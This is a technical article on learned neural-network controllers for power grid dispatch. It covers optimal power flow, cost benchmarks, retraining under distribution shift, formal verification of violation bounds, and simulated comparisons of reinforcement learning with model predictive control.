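# Learned Controllers in Power System Dispatch: Optimal Benchmarks, Retraining and Unfamiliar Operating States

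## Power dispatch and the controllers that learn it

Power system dispatch is the decision, repeated every few minutes, of how much electricity each generator and battery on a grid should produce. Supply has to meet demand at the lowest cost that the grid's physical limits allow. Grid operators normally compute the answer with optimisation software, but researchers have also trained neural networks to produce the same kind of answer, often much faster. A neural network that maps the observed state of the grid to dispatch decisions is called a learned controller, or policy. The requirements for trusting one depend on how exacting the job is and how much of it the controller takes over.

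### Who dispatches, and how often

In North America, organisations called balancing authorities match generation to demand, each within its own area. NERC, the corporation that develops the continent's reliability standards, describes how they work in its *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021). The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) balances a whole synchronised grid alone, while many authorities share the eastern grid. France has a national transmission system operator, RTE.

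Dispatch takes place on several timescales. A day ahead, operators schedule which power stations will run, since a steam plant can need hours to start. A real-time market then covers the difference between that schedule and actual demand. In the New England market, which Ferris describes in *Markets and Pricing* (2026), it does this in five-minute steps. Under the *Fifth Replacement Electronic Tariff* (2026) of the California Independent System Operator (CAISO), the operator decides every fifteen minutes which quick-starting units to switch on and computes a new dispatch every five minutes. As often as every four seconds, it also sends small corrections to generators on automatic generation control, a feedback loop that holds the grid's frequency steady. Faster still, the momentum of spinning turbines and the speed governors on individual generators respond within seconds, without any instruction.

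Dispatch has to be fast because grids store little of their electricity, so generators must produce nearly all of it at the moment customers use it. When generation falls short, the frequency of the alternating current drops below its nominal value, which is 60 cycles per second in North America. FERC's *Reliability Primer* (2024), by staff of the US federal energy regulator, explains that large frequency swings can damage turbine blades, and that a very low frequency triggers automatic disconnection of some customers to save the rest of the system.

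The second constraint is how much power each line can carry. Power spreads over every available path, so operators cannot send it down a chosen route and instead control the flow on a line mostly by choosing where to generate power. A line that carries too much for too long can suffer permanent damage or disconnect. Its load then shifts to neighbouring lines, which may overload in turn.

### Optimal power flow

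Optimal power flow (OPF) is the optimisation problem that finds the cheapest dispatch within these limits. The full version, AC-OPF, models alternating current as it behaves. In compact form:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\min_{p,\,q,\,V,\,\theta}\quad & \textstyle\sum_i c_i(p_i) && \text{(generation cost)}\\
\text{subject to}\quad & p_i - d_i = V_i \textstyle\sum_j V_j\,(G_{ij}\cos\theta_{ij} + B_{ij}\sin\theta_{ij}) && \text{(power balance)}\\
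& p_i^{\min} \le p_i \le p_i^{\max} && \text{(generator limits)}\\
& V_i^{\min} \le V_i \le V_i^{\max} && \text{(voltage limits)}\\
& |S_{ij}| \le S_{ij}^{\max} && \text{(line limits)}
\end{aligned}
$$

The index *i* runs over buses, the nodes where lines, generators and customers connect. Generation is *p*, demand is *d* and voltage is *V*. The symbol θ with two indices is the difference in voltage angle between the ends of a line, *G* and *B* are electrical constants of the network, and *S* is the flow. Reactive power *q*, the part of the flow that sustains voltage without delivering net energy, has a second balance equation of the same form and its own generator limits.

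DC-OPF is a linear approximation that fixes every voltage at its nominal value, assumes small angles and ignores electrical resistance. The balance equation becomes $p_i - d_i = \sum_j b_{ij}(\theta_i - \theta_j)$, where $b_{ij}$ is a constant of the line, and software solves the resulting problem quickly and reliably.

In a simple example, one line connects two generators. Unit A costs €20 per megawatt-hour and unit B costs €50. All 120 MW of demand is at B, and the line from A can carry at most 80 MW. The cheapest dispatch takes 80 MW from A and 40 MW from B, for €3,600 an hour. If a model instead outputs 84 MW from A and 36 MW from B, supply still equals demand, but the line carries 5% more than its limit. The cost falls 3.3% to €3,480 an hour only because of that overload.

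A cost gap, the relative difference between the cost of a controller's dispatch and that of a stated benchmark, therefore means little until the dispatch proves feasible. Feasible here means that it satisfies every generator, voltage and line limit once somebody computes the physical power flow. Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *ML-OPF-Bench*, a comparison of machine-learning methods for OPF, attach the same warning to negative cost gaps. (The choice of benchmark also moves the number.)

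### What makes the full problem hard

Real lines lose some power as heat. If the line in the example loses 2 MW, the dispatch of 80 and 40 MW leaves customers 2 MW short. DC-OPF ignores these losses, but correcting for them is not enough. *Solutions of DC OPF are Never AC Feasible* (2019) proves, under mild assumptions, that no DC-OPF solution satisfies the AC equations, even after total generation is corrected to match demand plus losses. Operators use DC-OPF anyway and adjust the result. *Quantifying the Cost of Restoring AC Feasibility for Approximate Optimal Power Flow* (2026) measured the smallest adjustment that satisfies the AC equations. On average, it changed generators holding 15.6% of total capacity and left costs 1.10% above the AC-OPF solution. The conventional alternative to a learned controller is therefore itself inexact.

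Solving AC-OPF directly means working with products of voltages, sines and cosines. The set of feasible dispatches is no longer convex, so a point halfway between two feasible solutions may be infeasible, and a solver can stop at a solution that is only locally optimal. *AC-Feasibility on Tree Networks is NP-Hard* (2014) proves that even deciding whether any dispatch can serve a given demand is NP-hard on networks without loops. In practice, no method can be expected to be both exact and fast in every case.

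Worst-case difficulty is a poor guide to ordinary cases, though. Johnson, Lauinger and colleagues (2025), in *ExaModelsPower.jl*, timed several solvers on 66 standard networks. Ipopt, a widely used open-source solver, solved all 66 single-snapshot problems on a conventional processor, taking about five seconds on average and about half a minute for the twelve largest. Both times fit well within a five-minute cycle. Problems that linked many time periods and included storage were harder. Of the 34 largest, Ipopt solved none within fifteen minutes, and the best solver on a graphics processor (GPU) solved 15. Some of the rest may have had no feasible solution.

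*Residual Correction Models for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025) reports that a neural network took 7 seconds on a 2,000-bus grid, compared with 93 seconds for AC-OPF. But the AC-OPF run used a Python package, and Johnson and colleagues' Ipopt runs averaged about four seconds on mid-sized networks, so much of the thirteenfold speedup probably reflects a slow baseline. The stronger argument for speed is that operators would like to solve larger problems that they currently simplify.

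### Security and looking ahead

One such problem comes from N-1 security, the requirement that the grid stay within limits after the loss of any single element. Operators must meet this requirement before anything fails. According to FERC, after a failure they have at most 30 minutes to bring the system back within normal limits and to a state that could survive another failure.

Suppose the 80 MW line in the example consists of two parallel 40 MW circuits. If one trips, the other has to carry the full 80 MW. Unless unit B can increase its output fast enough, the operator has to limit the flow to 40 MW beforehand and have B produce the other 80 MW. This raises the cost by €1,200 to €4,800 an hour, and the increase is the cost of security. A controller that ignored N-1 would look 25% cheaper on every day without a failure.

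Security-constrained OPF enforces this requirement by adding another set of network equations to the optimisation for every possible failure. In *An Augmented Lagrangian Method on GPU for Security-Constrained AC Optimal Power Flow*, Pacaud, Nurkanović and colleagues (2025) call the AC version an open challenge. On a grid with 500 buses and 256 possible failures, their method took under three minutes on a GPU, while the commercial solver Knitro took more than three hours. That grid is still small, as a recent US government competition on the problem included grids of up to 24,000 buses.

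Dispatch decisions also limit later ones, because generators can change their output only so fast and energy a battery discharges now is unavailable later. Model predictive control (MPC) accounts for this by optimising over a forecast horizon, applying only the first decisions, then solving again with newer data. CAISO's five-minute dispatch works this way. Each run covers many intervals, but only the instructions for the next interval are binding.

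Suppose demand in the example rises to 150 MW in the next interval and B can raise its output by at most 20 MW per interval. With the line full, B will have to supply 70 MW, so it must be producing 50 MW now. The right dispatch is 70 MW from A and 50 MW from B, at €3,900 an hour. A controller that used only current demand would choose 80 and 40 MW, which saves €300 an hour but leaves the system 10 MW short five minutes later.

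How far ahead to optimise is a matter of judgement, and a horizon can be too short. Slides published by the Energy Systems Integration Group (ESIG) give an example from California's heat wave of September 2022, when the real-time optimiser's horizon was only 50 minutes. On 6 September, rising prices made it economic within that window to discharge batteries early, and their charge peaked at a lower level than on the days before and after.

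### Two ways to train a controller

Most learned models for OPF are trained to reproduce an optimiser's solutions, one snapshot of the grid at a time. Liu and colleagues' benchmark is typical. They randomly varied the loads on a standard test network to create 50,000 cases and solved each one with a conventional solver. They then trained a small neural network to predict the solver's dispatch from the loads, using mean squared error as the loss. Cases without a feasible solution were left out of the data, so the network was never trained on them.

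The neural network usually predicts the output of every generator except one. A power-flow calculation then sets the output of this "slack" generator to balance the system. Prediction errors therefore tend to appear as overloaded lines, voltages outside their limits or a slack generator outside its operating range, and seldom as a mismatch between supply and demand.

Squared error also gives the same score to mistakes with different consequences. If the right answer for unit A is 80 MW, predictions of 76 and 84 MW score the same, but 76 MW only adds €120 an hour to the cost, while 84 MW breaks the line limit. Because the cheapest dispatch is often exactly at a limit, an unbiased predictor will violate it about half the time. Some methods add penalties for violations to the training objective, and others train on cost and physical equations without solved examples. How large the violations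 remain in practice has to be tested.

Reinforcement learning trains a policy without a teacher. The policy acts in a simulated grid, the simulator computes the resulting flows and returns a reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the expected sum of rewards over time, $\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R_t\right]$, where γ is at most 1 and discounts later rewards. *RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025) provides a set of such simulated environments, built with grid operators including RTE. Each episode covers a month in five-minute steps. In some tasks the policy adjusts generators and batteries, and in others it switches connections at substations. Lines fail without warning on several of the grids. The reward is a weighted sum of three terms, for keeping the grid running, for spare capacity on the lines and for the cost of redispatch.

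Such a policy can learn to prepare for what comes later, which snapshot imitation cannot teach. But a weighted reward only penalizes breaking a limit, so the policy gains by breaking it whenever the savings exceed the penalty. In the two-generator example, each megawatt moved from B to A saves €30 an hour, so any overload penalty below €30 per megawatt-hour would train the policy to overload the line. Marchesini and colleagues also offer versions of their tasks with the limits as separate constraints. They note, however, that training methods handle a cap on accumulated violations more easily than the kind of limit power systems need, which must hold at every step.

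The two families overlap in some cases. For example, the reinforcement learning method in Liu and colleagues' comparison makes decisions for a single snapshot, with no later steps to plan for.

### What role the model plays

The same trained network can carry very different risks depending on whether it is used in an advisory role, where a human or an optimiser receives its output and then decides, or in closed loop, where its output goes straight to the generators.

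ERCOT recently ran a new dispatch system, a conventional optimiser, in "open loop" before giving it control of the Texas grid. In open loop, the system computed dispatches that nobody had to follow. Mereness (2025) told ERCOT's board in *Real-Time Co-optimization Update* that the system controlled the grid for two hours on 11 September 2025. *RTC+B* (2025), an ERCOT market notice, confirms that it took over permanently on 5 December. The boundary between advising operators and controlling the grid is less sharp than those labels suggest. CAISO's operators review each dispatch before it goes out, but a new one is due every five minutes, so their review can hardly amount to an independent calculation.

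A third role is the warm start, where the model only gives a conventional solver its starting point. The solver still enforces the equations, so a poor guess slows it down or, at worst, keeps it from finding an answer. That can happen when an answer matters most. Bose, Hilmarsson and Suri (2026), in *Newton's Lantern*, report that networks trained by imitation give poor starting points for power-flow calculations on heavily loaded grids close to voltage collapse. They prove a lower bound on the number of solver steps that depends on the direction of the initial error and not on its size, so a network with a small average error can still give a poor starting point.

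### Distribution shift and assurance

Heavy loading of this kind is one case of distribution shift, a difference between the conditions a model was trained on and those it is used in. An unfamiliar operating state is a combination of load, generation, network layout or limits that the training data did not cover. To create such states, Yu, Ruan and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of Look-ahead Economic Dispatch Using Reinforcement Learning*, took a policy they had designed for a 30-bus grid with one line out of service and tested it with other lines out and with demand scaled from 80% to 120% of the original.

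A hot day is enough to produce a shift in the two-generator example. Heat lowers the safe capacity of the line from 80 to 70 MW. An optimiser reads the new limit from its input data and sends 70 MW. A network whose only input is demand keeps sending 80 MW. It also gives no warning, because a neural network returns numbers for any input. When CAISO's optimiser fails to find a feasible dispatch, the failure is visible and the tariff provides a manual procedure to fall back on.

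Assurance is confidence, justified by evidence that others can inspect, that a system will stay within stated limits under stated conditions. For a learned controller, those conditions must include the range of loads and network layouts, the model's role, and what happens when its output is wrong. A low average cost on test data from the same source as the training data is evidence about only a small part of these conditions.

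## What calculation and proof can show about a dispatch policy

Calculation and proof can answer some questions about a dispatch policy before anyone runs it on a simulated grid. For example, they can show how much a better policy could reduce costs, and how badly the policy being studied could violate a limit within a range of conditions specified in advance.

### The ladder of benchmarks

Researchers compare policies with several benchmarks, listed here roughly from lowest cost to highest. The perfect-foresight benchmark is the cost an optimiser would reach if it knew future demand, renewable output and prices exactly. No operator can reach it. The best policy without foresight is the cheapest of all policies that use only what the operator knows when making each decision. Stochastic optimisation approximates that policy by minimising the probability-weighted average cost over a set of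 possible futures. MPC on a point forecast plans for a single predicted future as though it were certain. The last benchmark is a simple rule, such as always scheduling enough generation for the highest demand expected.

Only the top two rungs have a guaranteed order. Write $C_{PF}$ for the expected cost with perfect foresight, $C^*$ for that of the best policy without it, and $C_\pi$ for that of any other policy π without foresight. Then $C_{PF} \le C^* \le C_\pi$, and the gap to perfect foresight splits into two parts:

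$$
C_\pi - C_{PF} \;=\; \underbrace{(C^* - C_{PF})}_{\text{cost of not knowing the future}} \;+\; \underbrace{(C_\pi - C^*)}_{\text{the policy's own error}}
$$

Textbooks call the first part the expected value of perfect information. Better forecasts can reduce it, but better training on the same information can reduce only the second part.

### An example with uncertain demand

Suppose demand in the next hour is equally likely to be 100 or 140 MW. The operator has to set a slow unit's output in advance, at €30 per megawatt-hour, and any surplus is worthless. If that output falls short of demand, a fast unit covers the difference at €80 per megawatt-hour.

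An operator who knew demand in advance would match it exactly, at an expected cost of €3,600 an hour. Without that knowledge, the best setting for the slow unit is 140 MW, which costs €4,200 whatever the demand. A controller that plans for the mean forecast sets the unit to 120 MW. That output costs €3,600, and an even chance of a 20 MW shortfall raises the expected cost to €4,400. A learned policy that sets the unit to 130 MW has an expected cost of €4,300.

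The learned policy's cost is therefore 19.4% above that of perfect foresight, 2.4% above the attainable best and 2.3% below that of the point-forecast controller. A vendor could truthfully advertise any of these figures. About the gap to perfect foresight, €600 of the €700 is unavoidable and the other €100 is due to the policy's own error.

The mean forecast does badly because it doesn't show how likely high demand is. Each extra megawatt from the slow unit always costs €30 and saves €80 if demand turns out high, so it lowers the expected cost whenever the chance of high demand exceeds 37.5%. The best setting is 140 MW above that threshold and 100 MW below it, never the mean. A rule of always covering the highest demand also sets 140 MW, so in this case the lowest rung of the ladder does as well as the second.

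The best achievable performance is much harder to calculate on a real grid. In *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Multi-Step Transition Lookahead*, Pla, Richard and colleagues (2026) study a controller that has exact information about where any sequence of its actions would lead over the next few steps, and only probabilities after that. They prove that finding the best policy is NP-hard when the exact information covers two or more steps. A nearly optimal policy is easier to find. Their method samples possible futures, solves the smaller problem those samples define, and combines the result with the actual forecast at each decision.

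For a fixed number of steps, the running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. But each pass takes a number of operations proportional to $N^{\ell+1}$, where *N* is the number of samples and ℓ the number of steps. With 100 samples and six five-minute steps, or half an hour, that comes to $10^{14}$ operations for every combination of state and action. Pla and colleagues tested the method on a benchmark of storage control at a wind farm, which is far smaller than a transmission grid.

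Analysts can still put bounds on a policy's error without knowing the lowest attainable cost. The error is at most the gap to perfect foresight and at least the gap to any known cheaper policy. In the example, an analyst who knew only the costs of perfect foresight and the point-forecast controller could say only that the learned policy's error is between zero and €700. Solving the stochastic problem raises the lower bound to €100. A learned policy that beats MPC on a point forecast may therefore still have plenty of room to improve.

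### When the probabilities change

If the chance of high demand falls from 50% to 20%, which is below the threshold, the best setting drops to 100 MW, at an expected €3,640 an hour. A frozen policy, meaning one left unchanged since training, still sets 130 MW. An optimiser that uses the old probabilities still gives 140 MW.

| Controller | Setting | Cost at 50% chance | Cost at 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
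| Perfect foresight | equal to demand | €3,600 | €3,240 |
| Best advance setting | 140 MW, then 100 MW | €4,200 | €3,640 |
| Frozen learned policy | 130 MW | €4,300 | €4,060 |
| Optimiser with old probabilities | 140 MW | €4,200 | €4,200 |
| Point-forecast controller with old forecast | 120 MW | €4,400 | €3,920 |

The outdated optimiser is now the most expensive controller, and the point-forecast controller, formerly the worst, beats both the optimiser and the learned policy. Optimisation and learning both depend on current information, although a learned policy may need retraining to use it.

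An operator who monitored only costs would miss the problem, because the frozen policy's expected cost fell by €240 an hour while its own error rose from €100 to €420.

Robust optimisation does not use probabilities. It takes a range of possible conditions and minimises the cost of the worst case within it. In the example, the robust setting is 140 MW at either probability, so it does not need updating as long as demand stays between 100 and 140 MW. When high demand is unlikely, this setting costs an extra €560 an hour.

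Finding the worst case is often the slowest step in robust optimisation. *L2O-CCG* (Zhou, Drgoňa and Dvorkin, 2026) replaces the exact search with a learned one and reports speedups of 10 to 100 times on a building's heating and cooling. An exact solver then checks the cost of each scenario the search returns, but this check cannot show that no worse scenario exists. The method therefore loses part of the guarantee that makes robust optimisation attractive.

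A general bound limits how much any shift in probabilities can change a policy's mean cost. If the cost *C* always lies between 0 and *M*, then

$$
\left|\,\mathbb{E}_P[C] - \mathbb{E}_Q[C]\,\right| \;\le\; M \cdot \mathrm{TV}(P,Q)
$$

where *P* and *Q* are the old and new distributions of conditions. TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that *P* and *Q* assign to any one event. In the example it is 0.3. The frozen policy never costs more than €4,700 an hour, so its mean can change by at most €1,410. The actual change was €240. Using the spread between its highest and lowest cost, €800, in place of *M* gives exactly that figure.

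The bound is of little use when *M* is the cost of a blackout. If a blackout costs €10 million for an hour, a total variation distance of 0.01 allows the mean cost to rise by €100,000 an hour, more than twenty times the policy's normal cost. To keep the possible change below 1% of normal cost, the distance would have to be about four in a million. Nobody could confirm that from operating data in a reasonable time, because even ruling out a single new kind of event at that frequency, with 95% confidence, would take more than six years of independent five-minute intervals without one.

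The bound is so weak because it must cover the case where all the shifted probability falls on states in which the policy causes a blackout. Ruling out that case requires knowing what the policy does in the states that become more likely.

### Searching for the largest violation

Formal verification of a neural network looks for the worst violation over every load in a stated range, not only among the cases sampled in testing.

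The classic method rewrites the trained network as an optimisation problem. Most such networks consist of ReLU units, neurons that output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. Let *a* be the input to a neuron, known to lie between a negative number *L* and a positive number *U*, and let *z* be its output. One binary variable *b* and four inequalities describe the neuron exactly:

$$
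z \ge 0, \qquad z \ge a, \qquad z \le U\,b, \qquad z \le a - L(1-b), \qquad b \in \{0,1\}
$$

The inequalities force *z* to be 0 when *b* is 0 and to equal *a* when *b* is 1. Everything else in the neural network is linear, and so are the DC power-flow equations. Together with the range of loads, they form a mixed-integer linear program, a type of problem for which mature software exists. The solver maximises the violation and returns its size and the load that produces it.

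In the earlier grid with two generators and an 80 MW line, a network with one neuron might set unit A to $72 + 0.4\max(0,\,d-100)$ MW, for demand *d* between 90 and 130 MW. When *b* is 0, the output is 72 MW. When *b* is 1, the output peaks at 84 MW, when demand is 130 MW, so the largest violation of the line limit is 4 MW. Test data with demand only up to 120 MW would not have shown a violation, because the output does not exceed 80 MW in that range.

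Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020) introduced this approach in *Learning Optimal Power Flow* for neural networks that imitate DC-OPF. They used networks with 150 neurons on grids with 9 to 300 buses, and let each load vary separately between 60% and 100% of its maximum. The largest violations they calculated were on average 6.7 times the largest in their 100,000 training and test cases. The difference was widest on a 118-bus grid, where the worst line overload was 15.6 MW in the data and 510.8 MW in the calculation. On a 57-bus grid, no combination of loads in the range could overload a line.

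Venzke and colleagues sped up the calculation by fixing every neuron that was always on or always off in their data, which was more than half of the neurons on average. This weakens these guarantees, because a load outside the data could switch a fixed neuron, and the program would not account for it. The calculated maxima are exact only if no load in the range switches a fixed neuron.

The worst cases lay at the edges of the load range. On three of the grids, checking only loads between 68% and 92% of maximum cut every worst case to less than a fifth of its size over the full range. This suggests that training a network on a wider range of loads than it will meet in use would reduce these worst cases.

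The same method can bound the cost gap if the conditions that define the true optimum are added to the program, but this is slower. On the 118-bus grid, the worst gap was 1.6%, compared with 0.2% in the data. On the two largest grids, the solver did not finish within three hours.

### From exact search to bounds

Each neuron that could be either active or inactive can double the number of cases to consider, and verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete (*E-Globe*, 2026). AC power flow adds products of variables, which makes verification harder still. Newer tools therefore start with a conservative approximation. They enclose each nonlinear function between two straight lines and carry these bounds through the network, which quickly gives a guaranteed upper bound on the violation. If that bound is too high to be conclusive, the tool splits the problem into smaller parts, where the lines fit more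 closely, and tries again. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes the leading tool of this kind.

Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, used the tool on grids of 57 to 793 buses. They also added the ceiling to the training objective, so that training reduced both the average error and the worst case the tool could not rule out. Some of their networks predicted generator settings and left the rest to an iterative power-flow calculation. The tool could not carry its bounds through that calculation. Other networks predicted the voltage at every bus. Simple algebra then gives all the flows, so the tool could check every type of limit.

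The table gives results for the voltage-predicting network on the 793-bus grid. Values are "per unit", meaning multiples of a fixed reference, so a voltage of 1 is the nominal level.

| Limit | Worst violation in 5,000 test cases, new training | Proven ceiling, ordinary training | Proven ceiling, new training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line flow | 0.08 | 38.33 | 2.12 |
| Bus voltage | 0.05 | 53.0 | 0.35 |
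| Generator active power | 0.76 | 3,820 | 4.66 |
| Generator reactive power | 0.54 | 3,559 | 6.72 |

The true worst case lies between the test result and the ceiling. Under the new training, this means that voltage could at worst exceed its limit by between 5% and 35% of the nominal level. The ceilings for ordinary training are so high that they reveal little about how the network would behave. Giraud and colleagues attribute the generator figures mainly to loose approximations and a five-minute limit on each calculation. The new training made the network much easier to verify but not clearly safer on the test cases, where the worst voltage violation rose from 1% to 5% of the nominal level.

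Giraud and colleagues acknowledge that even the improved ceiling of 0.35 is too high for a working grid. An operator can cap a generator setting that is out of range, but can't do the same for voltages and line flows, because they follow from physics. The results were better on the 57-bus grid, where the researchers proved that no load in the range would cause a line violation.

Verification tools are improving quickly. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) includes a benchmark of 69 questions about networks that predict AC-OPF solutions. Each question is whether a violation can exceed a given tolerance when the loads vary around a known case. The best tool settled 68 of them, proving that the violation stays within the tolerance in 62 and finding counterexamples in 6. The designers chose questions for which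 a simple gradient-based search found no violation, so the 6 counterexamples show that verification can catch failures that such a search misses. The designers also chose the tolerances and the size of the load changes, so the 62 proofs do not mean that 90% of such networks are safe.

### What the proofs leave out

A proof covers only the range of loads in its statement. Venzke and colleagues stopped at 100% of maximum load because DC-OPF often had no solution at higher loads, which are among the states that worry operators most. When no feasible dispatch exists, a violation does not show that the policy is flawed, so it helps to know how close a grid is to that point.

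*Identifying the Smallest Adversarial Load Perturbations that Render DC-OPF Infeasible* (Chevalier and Wheeler, 2025) calculates the smallest change in load that leaves DC-OPF without a solution. Any such harmful change gives an upper bound on the smallest one. Proving a lower bound requires a rule for adjusting generators that works for every change below that bound. The paper's method improves both bounds together until they meet. Even on a 14-bus grid, a conventional solver had found the right answer after an hour but still could not rule out an arbitrarily small harmful change.

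The proofs for OPF networks described above also assume that the grid's lines and their limits are fixed. If heat lowers the line limit in the two-generator example from 80 to 70 MW, the largest violation grows from 4 to 14 MW and the old certificate no longer applies. To cover N-1 security, an analyst would have to repeat the proof for each possible failure, and the 118-bus grid has 186 lines.

The proof also holds only for the physical model it uses, so a certificate based on DC power flow does not carry over to the AC grid. Giraud and colleagues used the AC equations, but the voltages their networks predicted imply a certain load at each bus, which may not match the actual load. On the 793-bus grid, the network trained for verification reproduced individual active loads with an average accuracy of only 84.9%, compared with 89.5% with ordinary training. The ceilings in the table therefore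 apply to the state the network predicts, which differs from the state the grid would settle into with the real loads.

The size of the neural network and the grid also still limits verification. The largest networks that Giraud and colleagues verified had three layers of 250 neurons, and their largest grid is much smaller than the 24,000-bus cases in the US competition on security-constrained OPF.

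Finally, relying on a proof means trusting the verifier, which can be wrong. Out of 3,373 questions in the main track, Ladner and colleagues list 94 results from the fourth-placed tool that were wrong or lacked a required counterexample, and one from the winner. The organisers generally do not know the right answers in advance, so they can detect a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. Rounding is another possible source of error, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic while the deployed network uses approximate numbers, which can change a result very close to a limit. Ladner and colleagues give as a longer-term goal the production of proofs that other software could check.

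### Guarantees over time

The OPF proofs above deal with one snapshot at a time, and Giraud and colleagues leave generator ramp-rate limits for future work. A controller that acts repeatedly needs a different kind of proof, for example that a grid which starts in a safe state will stay in one. Li and colleagues show how to check such properties with the same verifier, and note that many earlier methods scaled poorly to larger systems.

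*A New Neural Network Paradigm for Scalable and Generalizable Stability Analysis* (2025) uses formal proof for small power systems and sampled checks for medium-sized ones. It argues that if enough of both succeed, validity for the medium-sized systems is "almost assured", but this is an extrapolation and not a proof.

Conventional controllers also have conditional guarantees over time. Ghosh, Khurram and colleagues (2025), in *Baseline-improved Economic Model Predictive Control for Optimal Microgrid Dispatch*, prove one for model predictive control (MPC) on a microgrid, a small local grid with its own generation and storage. Forecasts reach only 24 to 48 hours ahead, while a large part of the bill can depend on the month's highest power import. The theorem compares MPC with a reference schedule, which can come from a simple rule and which the controller receives only as time passes. In the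 long run, the average cost of MPC is no higher than that of the reference. Over *T* steps, the average excess is at most a constant divided by *T*.

The proof reuses the controller's previous plan. At each step, the controller could drop the action it has just taken, keep the rest of the plan and add one more action at the end. The theorem assumes that there is always a final action that keeps the system within its limits and adds no more to the planned cost than one step of the reference. The new optimal plan costs no more than this extended plan, so whenever a step costs more than the reference, the planned cost of the remaining steps must fall by at least the excess. The planned cost starts at a finite value and cannot fall without limit, so the total excess is finite and its average per step shrinks to zero as the period grows.

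All of this requires a deterministic system, one that ends up exactly where the controller predicted. If demand differs from the forecast, the patched-up plan may cost more than expected or break a limit, and the argument fails. Suppose the reference policy in the uncertain-demand example with equal chances is "always set 140 MW", which costs €4,200 an hour. MPC would cost only €3,600 an hour if demand were certain to be 120 MW. With demand varying between 100 and 140 MW, it averages €4,400 an hour, €200 more than the reference, however long it runs.

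## Simulated comparisons of learning and optimisation under forecast error

Researchers compare learned policies and MPC by running both on the same recorded or synthetic data, because proofs do not establish how much performance each loses to forecast errors. They usually choose a single battery, a house or a small network, where they can simulate many days and often calculate a perfect-foresight benchmark.

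### Optimisers with ordinary forecasts

Hussain, Samar and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Evaluation of MILP, MPC, and Reinforcement Learning for Commercial Battery Dispatch*, simulated a 200 kWh battery at a commercial building in Portugal with rooftop solar panels. They used 15-minute measurements of demand and solar output from 2023. Electricity cost €0.20 per kilowatt-hour in the late morning and evening peaks, €0.10 for the rest of the day and €0.09 overnight, and exported power earned €0.055. Under this tariff, a battery saves money by charging on cheap or surplus power and supplying the building at peak times.

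The benchmark was an optimiser that knew each day's demand and solar output in advance. A second controller, which the researchers call MPC, solved the same problem assuming that each day would repeat the previous one. The third was a policy trained with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. It received the current demand, solar output, price, battery charge, time of day and season, but no forecast.

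Compared with having no battery, perfect foresight saved €7,734 over the year. MPC saved €7,675, or 99.2% of that. The learned policy added €1,284 to the bill.

The lack of a forecast cannot explain such a poor result. The tariff depends on the time of day, and the policy received both the time and the price. A timer that charged the battery overnight and used it only to cover the building's own peak demand would have saved money, because a kilowatt-hour bought for 9 cents replaces about 18 cents' worth of peak power after losses. Even an idle battery would have done better than the policy. Hussain and colleagues also blame a reward that counts only immediate costs, but those costs add up to the bill they wanted to reduce, and their discounting still gives a cost one day ahead 91% of its weight.

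Poor training is the more likely cause. The policy trained for 500,000 steps, about fourteen passes through the year, and the paper reports only one trained policy, so it is unclear whether another run would have done better. Training and testing also used the same year of data, which should have favoured the policy but means the experiment did not test it under new conditions.

The 99.2% for MPC may not carry over to a market with uncertain prices. Prices in this test were known in advance, so the forecast only had to get the rough shape of demand and sunshine right. The controller also planned once a day and followed that schedule until midnight. MPC usually replans with newer data, which might have improved the result slightly.

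The "oracle" solved each day separately and gave no value to energy left in the battery at midnight, so it would export surplus solar power in the afternoon at 5.5 cents and buy power after midnight at 9 cents for the next morning's peak. An optimiser with a two-day horizon would store the surplus when the battery had room. The true perfect-foresight saving is therefore probably somewhat larger than €7,734, and MPC's share of it smaller than 99.2%. *Emissions and electricity costs of residential PV-battery systems* (2026) similarly warns that the cost of its own reference controller, which has perfect information for the next 24 hours, is not a bound on what other policies can achieve.

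The published totals are also inconsistent. The paper reports that €7,734 is 24.6% of the bill without a battery, which implies a bill of about €31,400. But buying all of the building's 143.8 MWh at the peak price would have cost only €28,760, so at least one of these figures must be wrong. The ranking may well stay the same after a correction, since all three controllers used the same data, but the euro amounts deserve some caution.

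Chen, Kuo and Ou (2026), in *Cost-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking and Projection*, removed the difference in information by giving the learned policy and MPC the same 24-hour forecast, built from prices and loads one day and one week earlier. They simulated a 10 MWh battery trading hourly at New York prices. They trained the policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), another standard algorithm, on data from 2018 and 2019 with some artificial disturbances. They used data from January 2020 to choose which version of the policy to keep and did not change it afterwards.

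They then tested the frozen policy on two periods in 2020, from 1 February to 21 March and from 1 April to 7 June. The second period fell during New York's pandemic restrictions, when the average price spread within 24 hours dropped to 27.8% of its level in the training years. The table shows average profit per two-week window, after deducting $10 for wear per megawatt-hour charged or discharged. "Advice" is an extra layer that steers the policy away from trades whose forecast margin looks too small to cover that wear.

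| Controller | Profit before the collapse | Profit during the collapse | Energy traded during the collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trading | $0 | $0 | 0 MWh |
| Price-threshold rule | −$244.98 | −$258.60 | 33.46 MWh |
| MPC that ignores wear | −$400.11 | −$685.51 | 77.14 MWh |
| MPC that counts wear | $36.77 | $22.94 | 2.71 MWh |
| PPO without advice | $30.59 | $16.45 | 2.36 MWh |
| PPO with advice | $30.59 | $18.04 | 2.18 MWh |

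MPC that accounted for wear earned the most profit in both periods. The frozen policy with advice earned 83% of MPC's profit before the collapse and 79% during it, so the change in the market reduced the policy's profit by only a slightly larger proportion than MPC's.

The gap between the policy and MPC could easily be due to chance, though. The five policies differed only in the random seed used for training, and their results during the collapse had a standard deviation of $10.33. The gap of about $5 is therefore roughly one standard error of their average. Each average covers 20 two-week windows, but the periods lasted only 50 and 68 days, so the windows must overlap heavily and provide less independent data than 20 separate windows would. Both controllers also left the 10 MWh battery idle nearly all the time, moving only about 2 MWh in two weeks.

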